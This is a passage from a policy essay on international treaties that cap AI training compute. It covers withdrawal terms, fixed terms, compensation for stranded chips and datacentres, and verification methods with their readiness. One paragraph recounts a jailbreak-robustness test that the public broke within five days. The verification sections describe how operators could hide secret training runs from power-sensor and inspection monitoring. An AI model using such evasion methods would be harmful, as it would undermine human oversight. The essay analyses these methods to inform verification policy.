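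Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. If the United States or China decided to leave and keep its chips, the other could carry out the threat only by attacking a nuclear power's territory. The departing government might well doubt that its rival would do that. Both countries also sit on the council that approves where the chips go, and the withdrawal article leaves open whether a council member loses its say once it gives notice.

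The duty to give up chips also takes away much of the reason to leave lawfully. A state that wanted to race would lose its chips if it followed the procedure and would risk attack if it refused, so it might do better to stay in the agreement and train secretly. Helfer warns more generally that if exit terms are too demanding, states may not reach agreement at all, or may break the treaty in large numbers when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. By MIRI's reasoning, secret training in place of open withdrawal may still be an acceptable trade, because a secret project has to stay small enough to hide, but inspectors would have a much harder job.

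### Would they deter states from signing?

In the earlier example, a government signed because it could leave a bad agreement and lose only 2. If leaving meant giving up chips it valued at 15, it would stay in the bad agreement and lose 10. Its right to leave would then be worth nothing, so it would again value the agreement at −1 and refuse to sign.

For most countries, refusing the exit terms would not be much better than accepting them. Under MIRI's plan, members would deny chips to non-members and might attack their AI projects. Scher and colleagues describe being able to make and own chips without facing these measures as an incentive to join. A country with few chips would therefore lose little by accepting the exit terms.

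This reasoning does not apply to the United States and China, because without both of them there would be no coalition to deny anyone chips. They would also have the most to hand over, so the terms that make exit safest for everyone else would be hardest to sell to them. An American president would have to tell Congress that a later president could leave the agreement only by giving up most of the country's AI industry. Leaders who believed superintelligence might kill everyone could accept that, and might even welcome a restraint on their successors, but leaders who were unsure would want better insurance.

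Some less demanding measures would still help. Keeping chips in third countries or fitting them with mutual shut-off switches would make leaving less useful, even if the departing government didn't cooperate. An escalator clause like the one in the 1930 naval treaty could also slow the cuts if a non-member came close to the leading members. That would address the concern behind several of the real exits, though an outsider could then loosen the cap for everyone.

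### A fixed term instead

A government may be more willing to accept an expensive cut if it knows when the limits could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore proposes a five-year term. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

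Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. Such criteria are hard to write for AI. An expert council could judge whether researchers had made enough progress, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. The parties could wait for a period without AI accidents, but a state that wanted to keep the limits could stage accidents, and a good record with restricted models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. They could also require a model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one such test that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden tasks. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

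Finke would also let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, compared with MIRI's twelve. The main worry is that a country that had not signed might buy enough chips to match the leading members and build a large data centre in as little as four months, the fastest time so far. With four months' notice, a member could leave by the time that data centre opened, but under MIRI's terms it would have to wait another eight months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

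MIRI chose a long notice period to protect everyone else from the state that leaves, while Finke chose a short one to protect that state from outsiders. Finke's version is easier to sign but gives a rival little time to respond. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10^27 FLOP could be completed in four months, so a departing state that kept its chips could finish one about eight months after giving notice. Finke assumes that the parties cannot shut off each other's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

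If a fixed-term agreement had only a year or so left, a state that disliked the fourth yearly cut might accept it and wait for the agreement to expire, avoiding the penalties for leaving. But as Finke acknowledges, developers who expect the limits to end can spend that year preparing to race. Five yearly threefold cuts would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21. If the agreement then lapsed, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could go straight to a training run almost 250,000 times larger than the final cap allowed.

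Extending the limits would need the parties' agreement, so a state that wanted to race could let them expire, as New START's did. If the limits instead stayed in force until all the parties agreed that the conditions had been met, any party could keep the agreement from ending. A government that expected its rival to do this would have less reason to accept the next cut.

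## Who would pay for chips and data centres that a falling cap makes less useful?

In the earlier example, a state left the agreement because it would lose 7 from the third cut and could bear a loss of only 6. A payment of a little more than 1 would have kept it in. Governments have often paid companies, and occasionally rival states, to give up something valuable. A compute cap could cost much more than most of those deals, though probably less than the largest investment figures suggest.

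### What companies have committed

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Bloomberg's breakdown, reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026), is $1.3 trillion for future leases, some of them 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Some of the money is not for data centres. But the total leaves out existing leases and debt, as IT之家 notes in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimated that a slightly different group of seven companies already had $770 billion of debt and leases on their books, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

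AI developers also plan to spend heavily. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's stock-market filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses the same filing but puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Developers rent much of their compute from the big cloud companies, so adding either figure to the $3 trillion would count some data centres twice.

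Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. The figure is old and covers one company, but it suggests that the United States would have far more stranded compute than China (chips and data centres that lose value because a cap forbids the use they were bought for).

Companies have not yet spent most of the $3 trillion, and a cap would give them a reason to cancel or renegotiate some orders. The money already spent is harder to recover. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion on capital investments since 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) forecasts another $745 billion in 2026.

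Chips lose value quickly even without a treaty. The big cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If companies knew about a cut five years ahead, they could let their chips wear out and buy fewer replacements. But a company that had just signed a 30-year lease on a data centre would still owe 25 years of rent when the cut took effect.

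### How much of this does training use?

Owners could still use their chips for inference, so the loss depends on how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, and treats this as the company's total for research and development. It infers that Anthropic spent another $2.7 billion on inference. On these figures, research and development took about 60 per cent of the company's compute spending.

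The final training run that produces a finished model uses a small part of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI estimates the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. Most of the rest goes on experiments and models that the companies never release.

The leading developers also probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. If they all divided their compute as Anthropic did, their research would take less than 30 per cent of the world total, and their final runs at most 3 to 7 per cent. A high cap that blocked only the biggest final runs might leave very few chips idle. A low cap combined with MIRI's ban on much AI research could free most of the 30 per cent, plus whatever smaller developers use for training.

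How many of the freed chips a company could still use would depend on demand for inference. Suppose a company has 60 chips for research and 40 for inference, and the agreement ends its research. If demand for inference then doubles, the company needs 80 chips and 20 are idle. If demand stays the same, 60 are idle, and if it falls by a quarter, 70 are idle.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that in mid-2026 demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Companies could probably have switched many research chips to inference then and found customers. But better models bring in new customers and uses, and a cap might slow that growth. Efficiency gains would also let each chip serve more people.

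Even chips that stay in use could lose value. If thousands of research chips enter the rental market and the price falls from $2 an hour to $1, owners earn half as much for each hour rented. MIRI's proposed limits on chip production might partly offset the fall in price by making existing chips scarcer, but more of the loss would then fall on chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC.

### One chip under two schedules

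Suppose a chip costs $30,000, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, and its owner writes it off over five years. It earns back $6,000 a year in training but would earn only $3,000 a year in inference. A sudden low cap ends its use for training after the first year. Under a gradual schedule, its use for training falls by a quarter each year, and the owner fills the freed time with inference.

| Year | No cap | Sudden low cap | Gradual schedule |
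|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $5,250 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,750 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $18,000 | $22,500 |

The owner loses $12,000 per chip under the sudden cap and $7,500 under the gradual one. For ten million such chips, the losses would be $120 billion and $75 billion. A rich government could afford the larger sum, which is about 27 times what the ozone treaty's fund has given out in grants but only about a sixth of the $745 billion that four companies may invest in 2026.

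Buyers who know the schedule can also protect themselves by paying less for chips. A chip bought at the start of year three would earn $17,250 over its five years, so nobody should pay more than that for it. A government that announces its cuts early therefore has fewer losses to compensate, if buyers believe it.

How gradual the losses are depends on the starting cap. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP, a training run would need so few chips that nearly all the large training clusters would lose their purpose on the first day, and further cuts would strand few more chips. If it started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold each year, owners would have written off every chip bought on the day of signing before the cap reached 10^24.

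### What earlier payments bought

Governments have handled similar losses in several ways, as the table shows.

| Case | Who paid | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund | Mostly richer states, for projects in developing ones | $4.5 billion in grants | Very high compliance, with some illegal production |
| Russian weapons uranium | American buyers paid Russia | About $17 billion | Russia delivered all 500 tonnes |
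| German lignite plants | The German government paid two companies | Up to €4.35 billion | Closures, some early and some late |
| German nuclear phase-out | The German government paid four companies | €2.4 billion | The companies dropped their claims |
| Warship hulls, 1922 | Each navy bore its own costs | No payment between states | The hulls became aircraft carriers |

The Multilateral Fund has supported 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries (Multilateral Fund, *Pioneering environmental change*). It pays the extra cost of converting a factory to give up a chemical, so it does not compensate a country for everything it might have earned. For larger programmes it pays in instalments and can withhold money from a country that misses its targets. IGSD (2023), an environmental advocacy group, credits the fund with much of the treaty's success. Almost all parties have also met their first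 targets for HFCs (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026).

But payment did not guarantee compliance. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories, yet the illegal CFC-11 emissions from the east of the country came years later. The money paid to close known factories, but it gave other producers no reason to comply.

Donors can also cut their contributions while the obligations grow. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives an expert estimate that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The $360 million of new money is almost a third less than the $526 million that donors were due to contribute for 2024 to 2026 under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. A state that accepted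 ten years of compute cuts in return for payments would face the same risk.

The uranium deal is the best example of paying a former enemy. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium to make fuel for power stations before shipping it. American power companies bought the fuel, so electricity customers paid most of the bill and got electricity in return. In the late 1990s Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of the payment, and the deal stalled until Congress provided $325 million to buy some of it. Russia completed the deliveries in 2013, although relations with Washington had become much worse.

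Germany compensated its own industry. Under its 2020 plan to end coal power by 2038, it offered RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion to close plants that burned lignite, a particularly dirty type of coal. In return, the companies gave up their right to sue. RWE later agreed to finish by 2030 without further compensation, but it kept two units running until 2024 because Russia had cut off gas supplies. Critics objected that the rising price of carbon permits would have made many of the plants unprofitable anyway. A similar objection would apply to AI data centres. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending on them may never pay off, so governments would have to avoid compensating companies for losses that the cap did not cause.

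### When owners can sue

The nuclear payments followed years of litigation. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, the Swedish company Vattenfall sought more than €4 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take governments to arbitration. In 2021 it settled for about €1.4 billion, which is part of the €2.4 billion in the table. Vattenfall's reactors had been shut for ten years by then, so Germany was paying to end the lawsuits.

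RWE claimed €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a ban on burning coal for electricity from 2030. In 2022 a Dutch court found that the government owed no compensation, partly because the power companies could have seen the ban coming and had years to adapt. RWE later dropped its arbitration case. Companies might likewise have weaker claims against a schedule of compute cuts than against a sudden low cap. A state could still face claims after leaving an investment treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

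Scher and colleagues expect the US government to owe compensation if it takes private chips for public use. If a rule only limits how owners use their chips, American courts weigh the loss and the owner's reasonable expectations, and an owner who can still run a profitable inference business would often lose a claim for compensation. To avoid arbitration claims by foreign owners, the parties to a compute agreement could set the compensation rules themselves and exclude other claims.

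### Keeping the asset in use

The 1922 naval treaty reduced losses by letting navies reuse some of what they would otherwise have scrapped. Each power could turn two unfinished or surplus capital ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States built the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan built the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. These conversions saved money and probably made the treaty easier to accept, but they also gave Japan two of the carriers it used to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

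Switching chips from training to inference is even cheaper, but it is much easier to reverse than the uranium deal. That deal produced fuel that nobody could use in a bomb without enriching it again. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Governments could pay to replace the cables, although an owner with physical access might put the fast ones back.

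Leaving the chips in use keeps compensation low, but a country could later use them to break the limits. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips because existing models are useful, and accept that this would give less warning of a breakout.

### MIRI's offer to chip owners

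MIRI's draft includes storage and compensation programmes, but mainly to find chips. Within 120 days, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility. Governments could buy chips and move them there. Owners could also keep their chips, store them there and use them remotely, with cheap electricity as an incentive. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them in secret.

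Scher and colleagues rate these programmes as most useful for finding domestic clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, which are hard to detect by other means. They don't list this use for clusters of 10,000 or more, whose owners could usually leave the chips where they are. A hundred H100s would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so the scheme could be fairly cheap. But it would do little for the companies that own most of the compute, because they would keep their chips and their loss comes from the training ban. The draft softens that loss by exempting safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, some of which could involve training above the cap.

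### Paying people to build more

A company that expects compensation has less reason to stop building before a deal. If the government promised to cover any loss, the owner in the example would buy another $30,000 chip even the day before a low cap took effect. Developers might already rush to train before a cut, and a promise of full compensation would also encourage them to build quickly.

Paying to get rid of something can lead people to make more of it, as happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and from the mid-2000s factories in China, India and elsewhere could earn carbon credits by destroying it. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories produced more of it when they could earn credits. The EU banned these credits from its carbon market in 2013.

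A cut-off date can discourage companies from buying chips just to claim compensation, if it comes early enough. Under the Kigali Amendment, factories in most developing countries could qualify for money to convert if they existed before January 2020, more than three years after governments adopted the amendment. Companies that had already switched from CFCs to HFCs can also receive money to convert a second time. For compute, governments could pay only for chips delivered before the talks became public. They would need reliable records of who owned what on that date, and a company that bought chips in good faith a week later would get nothing.

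Germany used auctions to close plants that burned hard coal. Owners bid for compensation, and the government lowered the maximum payment from €165,000 per megawatt in 2020 to €89,000 by the final rounds. After that, it could order plants to close without paying, so owners had a reason to close early. Vattenfall won compensation in the first auction for its Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only five years before. Governments could run similar auctions for AI chips, buying first from the owners who asked for the least.

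### Would rivals pay each other?

An American president would find it very hard to send money to Chinese AI companies, or a Chinese leader to American ones. American money has reached Chinese companies indirectly through the Multilateral Fund, of which the United States has been one of the largest donors and China the largest recipient. But those payments came from many donors over decades, and went to makers of products such as refrigerators and foam. Unlike China today, Russia was also desperately short of money when it agreed to sell its uranium.

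The two governments are more likely to follow the naval powers, with each compensating its own industry. American taxpayers would then pay most of the compensation, which would go to some of the world's richest companies. That might be unpopular at home, but no money would go to a rival. American negotiators could also ask China for something in return for bearing the larger bill, such as access for inspectors. Payments between states would make more sense for late entrants, which would need less money.

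### Owners with a reason to lobby

The costs of each cut would fall on a few companies that can afford to fight it. Suppose a company owns a million of the chips in the example and would lose $12 billion from a sudden cap. A lobbying campaign with a 5 per cent chance of preventing the cap would be worth up to $600 million to the company. If the government covered 80 per cent of the loss, the same campaign would be worth only $120 million. Weaker opposition from companies could therefore justify compensation even if no court required it.

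AI investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a campaign group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Lenders and landlords would also have reason to resist a cap if it made it harder for AI companies to pay their debts or rent. Chinese companies cannot campaign as openly, but local governments that have paid for data centres could press Beijing to protect them.

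A gradual schedule gives these owners several chances to block further cuts. It might also weaken their opposition, because companies that moved their chips to inference after the first cut would have little left to defend in training. The main worry is companies that kept buying training chips in the hope that the government would give way. If governments paid an instalment after each cut took effect, a company that helped to block the third cut would lose its third payment.

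## Should each cut wait until it can be verified?

Compensation does little for a government that suspects its rival of ignoring the cap. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The two states could agree to lower the cap only when inspections would let each catch the other breaking the new limit. But a lower cap is harder to verify, and training methods would keep improving while the inspectors got ready.

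### Why lower limits need more inspection

Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, made this argument about nuclear weapons in 1960. Suppose a treaty lets two states keep 200 well-protected missiles each. Wiesner estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. Inspectors could hardly miss hundreds of extra missiles, so fairly light inspection would be enough. But if the treaty banned missiles altogether, a few dozen hidden ones might decide a war, so inspectors would have to be almost certain of finding them.

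Wiesner therefore wanted states to keep a substantial, legally permitted nuclear force at first and reduce it as they gained confidence in the inspectors. At the time, even the best estimates of existing nuclear stockpiles could be off by 50 to 500 large weapons, so going straight to zero would have been reckless.

Compute caps pose the same difficulty. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. That is safe enough at first, but the margin shrinks with every cut. The table assumes the illustrative threefold cut each year.

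| Cuts so far | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it at full speed | H100s needed to reach it in three months at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 260 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 86 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 29 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 10 |

After three cuts, a single H100 could reach the cap in about 14 months, so governments could not restore the two-year margin even by monitoring every cluster of two or more chips. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

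Wiesner's remedy was to stop reducing weapons until inspection caught up. That works less well for AI because, unlike a missile, a training run of a given size becomes more powerful while the parties wait. If they postponed the cuts for three years, inspectors would still only have to look for runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the cap would by then be 27 times too loose.

### What inspectors might learn

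Inspection can also endanger the state that submits to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. If no level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other, both keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

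Suppose one government will accept a cap only if it has an 83 per cent chance of catching a secret training run in time, but its rival will tolerate only enough inspection to give a 60 per cent chance. The two can't agree on a cap, and a lower cap would widen the gap between them, because inspectors would have to enter more and smaller sites to achieve the same 83 per cent.

*The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter by Allan Krass published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a case of this kind. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. American leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack, and the flights might have given warning of one. But the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information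 about where they were. The photographs would have supplied that information, and the Soviet Union refused the proposal.

A register of every data centre would have the same double use, especially under a draft that allows military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Inspectors who read a developer's code could also take home its best training methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this tension the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It addresses the hard case, in which inspectors also have to check secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies.

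Others think inspectors would reveal little that a rival could not already learn. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that staff constantly move between AI companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal channels, and that spies can bribe or coerce insiders or break into company networks. This argument is fairly convincing for commercial developers' training methods, but less so for military projects, which governments guard better and would be most reluctant to open to inspectors.

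Wiesner discussed a plan by the lawyer Louis Sohn that might help. Inspectors would at first search only part of a country, chosen unpredictably, and then a larger share as weapons were reduced. For compute, inspectors might visit a random selection of data centres before the first cut and more before each later one. If a state has 100 data centres and needs to use ten of them to cheat, inspectors who visit 20 have a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the ten. If it needs only one, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and inspectors would have to visit 90 to raise it back to 90 per cent. Gradual access would therefore make the early cuts easier to accept, but not the later ones.

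### Sixteen years to verify a nuclear test limit

The closest precedent is the limit on underground nuclear tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two, so a test that seemed to be 150 kilotons might have been 75 or 300. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet site carried the waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions seem larger.

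The two sides had agreed to exchange data about the rock and some past explosions only when they ratified the treaty. The data would have helped to settle the matter, but the United States would not ratify without better verification.

In 1988 the two governments tried out the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. New inspection rules followed in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit, so very large tests did not resume during the delay, but the limit did not fall in the 16 years before the treaty took effect.

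In 1984 Japan's foreign minister, Abe Shintaro, proposed that states start by banning every underground nuclear test large enough for existing instruments to detect reliably, then lower the limit as detection improved. Governments never adopted this plan, and in 1996 they went directly to a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. Detection had improved greatly by then, but the Cold War had also ended, and neither Russia nor the United States had tested for several years, so they had less to give up.

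The total ban is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Before the US Senate rejected it in 1999, the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* argued that it met none of the criteria for a good arms control agreement. One common objection was that small tests might go undetected. In 2006 the treaty's unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, but critics could still worry about smaller tests.

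Limits on training compute are harder to verify than bans on nuclear tests or CFC-11, for two reasons. Seismic waves from a nuclear test and CFC-11 in the air both reach instruments abroad, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Also, weapon designers usually learn less from a nuclear test too small to detect than from a large one, whereas better methods make small training runs more and more useful.

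### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to track new AI chips from the factory, because so few companies make them, but they think finding chips already hidden will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the cap falls. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but about 260 H100s are enough to violate even MIRI's starting cap.

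Sales and ownership records account for more chips than searches for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, because it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

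Governments with legal powers and spies would do better than researchers using public sources. But even if they found 99.9 per cent of the chips, 20,000 would still be missing. If those were H100s in the hands of one state, they could perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP in three months at half speed, nearly 80 times the starting cap of 10^24 FLOP and about 2,100 times the cap after three cuts. A government that insisted on ruling out any violation would therefore reject even the starting cap. In practice it would have to accept some risk and rely on spies and whistleblowers to make hiding 20,000 chips dangerous.

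### Checking what the chips do

Human inspectors need the least preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could immediately start sending inspectors to data centres to count chips and install cameras. AI Frontiers also proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. The companies already keep most of these records. However, rival states have never tried this, and inspectors inside known laboratories would not see a secret one elsewhere.

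Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The level of assurance depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A smaller training run needs fewer people, so these methods also work less well as the cap falls.

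Automatic checks could reveal less to a rival and cover more chips, but they are less mature. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small model. The system then treated any different pattern as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

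This is an impressive result for one chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The operator could also corrupt the initial recordings that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the system missed all of one disguised training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing a chip has done. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a chip's declared capacity, a figure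 that can exceed 100 because secret work may use a faster number format. One deceptive schedule hid at least 41 per cent. Repeating the declared work under the observed conditions, along with other restrictions, reduced the most work that could go undetected to 5.9 per cent.

Even 5.9 per cent is a lot under a low cap. If the same share applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. After three cuts to the cap, hiding a forbidden run would take less than two hours. To rule out one such run in three months, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.13 per cent of the data centre's capacity at the start, and all but 0.005 per cent after three cuts.

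Random checks might achieve this. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on LessWrong, explains a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya in which a glass splitter copies all the data leaving a data centre. The rival's computer records only a short fingerprint of each piece. Inspectors later choose outputs at random, and the operator repeats the calculations in a sealed room, where both sides can confirm that the results match without anyone taking away the model. If *n* random checks find no violation, inspectors can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. They would need about 2,300 clean checks to bring that limit below 0.13 per cent, and 63,000 to bring it below 0.005 per cent.

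Computers could probably handle tens of thousands of checks in three months. But Cankaya designed the scheme for inference, and training is harder to check because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. The data leaving a building also might not reveal a secret run whose results stay inside.

A simpler approach is to audit records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for cloud companies under US export controls. The companies would calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed used and the time in seconds, and would report the totals twice a year. After three cuts, a customer with 16 H100s could complete six forbidden runs between reports.

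### How long until they are ready?

Estimates of when states could verify limits differ because they refer to different methods and standards of proof. Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade both built-in chip features and external sensors until research advances substantially.

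In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as a meter inside each chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of secure device, which could be added to existing chips to monitor their work, might take less than two years to design and test.

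| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | With relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| A secure device added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
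| Meters built into chips | 5.5 to 8 years, including wide use | Ansari |

Companies have started to build some of the equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which repeats calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Racks are far smaller than the data centres a treaty would cover, but such tests are more informative than another estimate.

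### A rule for each cut

A rule that ties cuts to detection needs a precise detection target. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, aim to notice within about a month if a state diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. A compute agreement could likewise specify the size of secret training run that inspectors must find, how quickly, and with what probability.

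The parties could test the inspectors before each cut. A separate team would hide training runs just above the new limit among the ordinary work of real data centres, and put a few small clusters in unlisted buildings. If the team hid 30 runs and the inspectors found them all, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the inspectors would find at least 90 per cent of similar runs. If the inspectors missed one, the same confidence would require 46 tests in total. The results would give little evidence about tricks the team had not thought of, so it would have to change its hiding methods from one cut to the next.

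The agreement would also have to say what happens when the inspectors fail.

| Result of the tests | Effect on the cut |
|---|---|
| Inspectors meet the target | The cap falls as planned |
| They have full access but miss the target | The cap still falls, and owners switch off the chips that inspectors cannot check |
| One state refuses access | The other may postpone its own cut, and the first must switch off its unchecked chips |

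Where inspectors can't adequately verify what chips are doing, the chips can be switched off instead, as MIRI's draft provides. This is crude, but it is reliable for chips whose location inspectors know. A state that refused access might also refuse to switch anything off, but its rival would then know about the problem before making the next cut.

### Using inspection to block a cut

The main advantage of such a rule is that neither government has to rely on the other's promise. Before accepting a lower cap, each would know how likely it was to catch a violation. A government that wanted the next cut would also have a good reason to pay for better inspection and to open its own data centres to inspectors.

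A government that did not want the next cut would have the opposite incentive. Even without a formal veto, it could dispute test results, deny visas to inspectors or keep military sites closed. It could also demand a standard of proof nobody could meet. Cold War negotiators used both tactics. *Arms Inspection* sums up their positions in two slogans, "no more disarmament than there is control" and "no more control than there is disarmament". The United States usually took the first position and the Soviet Union the second. SIPRI gives an example from the talks that led to the 1972 missile freeze. President Nixon told negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. According to the chief American negotiator, Nixon must have known that Moscow would probably refuse.

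Some of these demands were sincere, but outsiders often cannot tell which. SIPRI also points out that judging whether a state has broken a treaty is partly political. A fixed target and an outside testing team would leave less room for argument, but governments would still have to agree on who chooses the team.

Delay does much more harm here than it did with nuclear tests. At the illustrative rate, a cap that waited five years for Harack and colleagues' methods would be 243 times too loose, and one that waited for meters in every chip would be between about 420 and 6,600 times too loose.

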